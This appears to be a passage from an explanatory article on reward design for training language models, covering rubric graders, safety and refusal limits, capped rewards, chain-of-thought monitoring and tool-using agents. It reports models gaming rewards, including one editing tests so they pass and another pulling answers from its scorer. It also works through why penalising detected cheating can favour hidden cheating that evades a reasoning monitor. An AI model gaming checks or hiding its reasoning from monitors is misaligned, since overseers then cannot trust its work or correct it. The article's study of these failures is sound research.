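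Changing how the criteria are combined can't fix a grader's mistakes or a rubric's omissions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that stronger graders greatly reduced the problems caused by grader mistakes, but not those caused by omissions. When a rubric omitted important failures, graders that used it preferred the trained model, while graders without a rubric preferred the original model. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the ways models earn undeserved points.

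*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the checklist at every training step, so that a model can't rely on one template that fits the whole list. This makes known criteria harder to exploit, but a failure that no criterion covers still has no effect on the reward.

### Separate limits for harm and refusal

Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues published in 2023, treats safety and helpfulness as separate objectives and uses constrained optimisation. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) recommends this approach to counter "criterion bleeding", in which a model satisfies one criterion at the expense of another.

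A developer might accept unsafe answers to at most 1% of test prompts and needless refusals of at most 5% of harmless ones. In the automated tests by Mu and colleagues, the model trained on human comparisons narrowly meets the first limit but exceeds the second by more than ten percentage points. The model trained with rules narrowly exceeds the second limit and gives unsafe answers at six times the permitted rate. It has the higher F1 score, but neither model meets both limits.

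A model can meet a limit on its average violation rate and still fail seriously on one topic. If 1% of requests concern explosives, a model that answers all of them in full and makes no other mistakes meets a 1% limit. A separate limit for each topic would prevent this, but each topic would then need its own Lagrange multiplier and enough test prompts to measure a low violation rate.

### Rewards with a ceiling

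The methods above change how several scores combine. A model can also exploit errors in a single reward model, especially by pursuing extremely high scores. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, limit what such scores are worth. Despite the title, their method doesn't add a shaping term. It transforms the existing reward:

r′ = σ(r − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

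Here, r is the reward model's score for the new answer and r_ref is its score for a reference answer to the same prompt, written by the model from before this training. The result is the probability, according to the reward model, that people would prefer the new answer.

If both answers have the same score, r′ is 0.5. A lead of 2 points raises it to 0.88 and a lead of 5 to 0.993. Extending the lead from 5 points to 10 adds less than 0.007. Because r′ always rises with the score, the highest-scoring answer to a given prompt still gets the highest reward. But the KL penalty doesn't shrink with the gain, so the penalty for moving far from the original model to reach an extreme score now outweighs the gain.

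The researchers trained Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, with several transformations and compared its answers with those from before reinforcement learning. A language model chose the better answer in each pair. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length because judges often prefer longer answers.

| Reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 899 |
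| Original score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Score clipped near its running average | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid of the lead | 70.8% | 1,207 |

With the original score, the reward kept rising while the answers became much worse. Clipping did not help, possibly because its upper limit moved up with the average reward. The sigmoid did best, but Fu and colleagues found that it hardly improved the best version of the model reached during training. It mainly keeps the model good for longer, so developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. With another small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, training didn't collapse even without the sigmoid.

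All these tests concerned preferences about dialogue, so they don't show how the method affects the balance between harmful help and refusal. With several scores, the result would also depend on whether the developer applies the sigmoid before or after combining them. Suppose a harmful answer scores 10 points above its reference on helpfulness and 4 below on safety, while a safe answer scores 1 above on helpfulness and 3 above on safety. With equal weights, adding the differences before applying the sigmoid favors the harmful answer, 6 to 4, while applying the sigmoid to each difference and then adding favors the safe answer, about 1.68 to 1.02.

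| | Harmful answer | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid of the sum | σ(6) ≈ 0.998 | σ(4) ≈ 0.982 |
| Sum of the sigmoids | σ(10) + σ(−4) ≈ 1.02 | σ(1) + σ(3) ≈ 1.68 |

Transforming each score separately keeps extreme helpfulness from outweighing the danger, but it also limits how low the safety score can go. Lagging by 5 points on safety then reduces the reward almost as much as lagging by 20, so the reward barely distinguishes a bad answer from a catastrophic one.

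### When a penalty targets a sign of bad behaviour

In the medical experiment, the worse answers were also four times as long. The researchers cut the answers by 42%, but appropriateness did not change because vital advice was still missing or unclear. This suggests that a penalty on length would not have fixed the problem.

Rewards for signs of good behavior can fail in the same way. *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs*, from ICLR Blogposts, reports that early versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, exploited format rules. Some answers contained placeholder phrases such as "thinking process here" where the reasoning belonged.

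The same review describes cheating on tasks, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet editing a file of tests so that they all passed and OpenAI's o3 retrieving answers from the program scoring it. Models often write a plan to cheat in their reasoning, or chain of thought, so a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch cheating that is hard to see in the finished work. A developer might therefore want to penalise every such plan the monitor finds.

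In 2025, Baker and colleagues studied penalties that apply only when a monitor detects misbehaviour. According to a summary in ICLR Blogposts, a model trained with these penalties may develop more sophisticated misbehaviour that the monitor misses.

Suppose honest work earns 0.3 points on average because the task is hard, cheating earns 1, and detection subtracts 2. If the monitor catches 90% of open cheating, which the model describes in its reasoning, open cheating earns an average of 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 points. If the monitor catches only 10% of hidden cheating, which the model doesn't describe, hidden cheating earns an average of 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 points. The penalty therefore makes open cheating the worst choice but leaves hidden cheating better than honest work. Making honest work the best choice would take a penalty of more than 7 points, and the monitor would still have to catch 10%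 of hidden cheating. The developer also loses the monitor's warning, because a monitor might find nothing whether the model is honest or hides its cheating.

OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* states that the company avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning so that monitors remain useful. The reward for GPT-5's safe completions follows this approach, because its two reward models see only the prompt and the final answer. An earlier training stage teaches the model to reason about the safety policy, but it uses examples instead of rewards.

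OpenAI has not always followed this practice. It found that automated graders had been given access to the reasoning in a limited part of the training of some released models. It corrected the faulty reward calculations and reported no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in an outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

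Other researchers reward the reasoning deliberately. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) aims for safe answers that rest on safe reasoning. For harmful prompts, part of the reward is higher the earlier the model shows awareness of the danger, and zero if it never does. This may help a model that would otherwise notice the danger too late. But a model could also earn this reward by starting with a standard warning, whatever it did next. A separate reward for the safety of the final answer reduces the benefit of this trick but doesn't remove it.

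### One policy for all the rules

All these methods split the reward into parts and train a single policy to satisfy them. GPT-5's training comes closest to using a set of options, since the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a partial but safe answer, and a refusal with alternatives. However, the same network produces all three types of response, without separate sub-policies or rules for when each may begin or end.

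An agent that uses tools also needs more options than answering or refusing. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal is all-or-nothing, whereas an agent needs a limit on the scope of its actions. For example, if a user asks an agent to delete old drafts from one folder, refusing would fail the user, but deleting the whole disk would exceed what the user allowed. A shield that gives the agent access only to that folder would let it delete the drafts and prevent it from deleting files elsewhere.

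*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains tool-using agents with a reward that again adds several parts. A judge gives up to 3 points for safe and appropriate behaviour, correct formatting earns up to 2, and each turn longer than 400 tokens (short pieces of text) carries a penalty of

(L − 400)/400,

where L is the number of tokens. A single turn of 1,600 tokens therefore loses 3 points, as much as perfectly safe behaviour can earn. An agent that needs a long turn to check whether an action is safe may do better to skip the check.

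The judge compares complete runs, so it can rank an agent that refuses at the start above one that gives up halfway. Stopping partway can be unsafe, as it was for the car that abandoned its lane change. For example, an agent that stops while moving customer records to a new database can leave both databases incomplete. An option for this job could start only when a backup exists and end only when the agent has moved every record or restored the old database. Neither this method nor the training of GPT-5 includes such options, so their results don't show whether a hierarchical policy would make a language-model agent safer.
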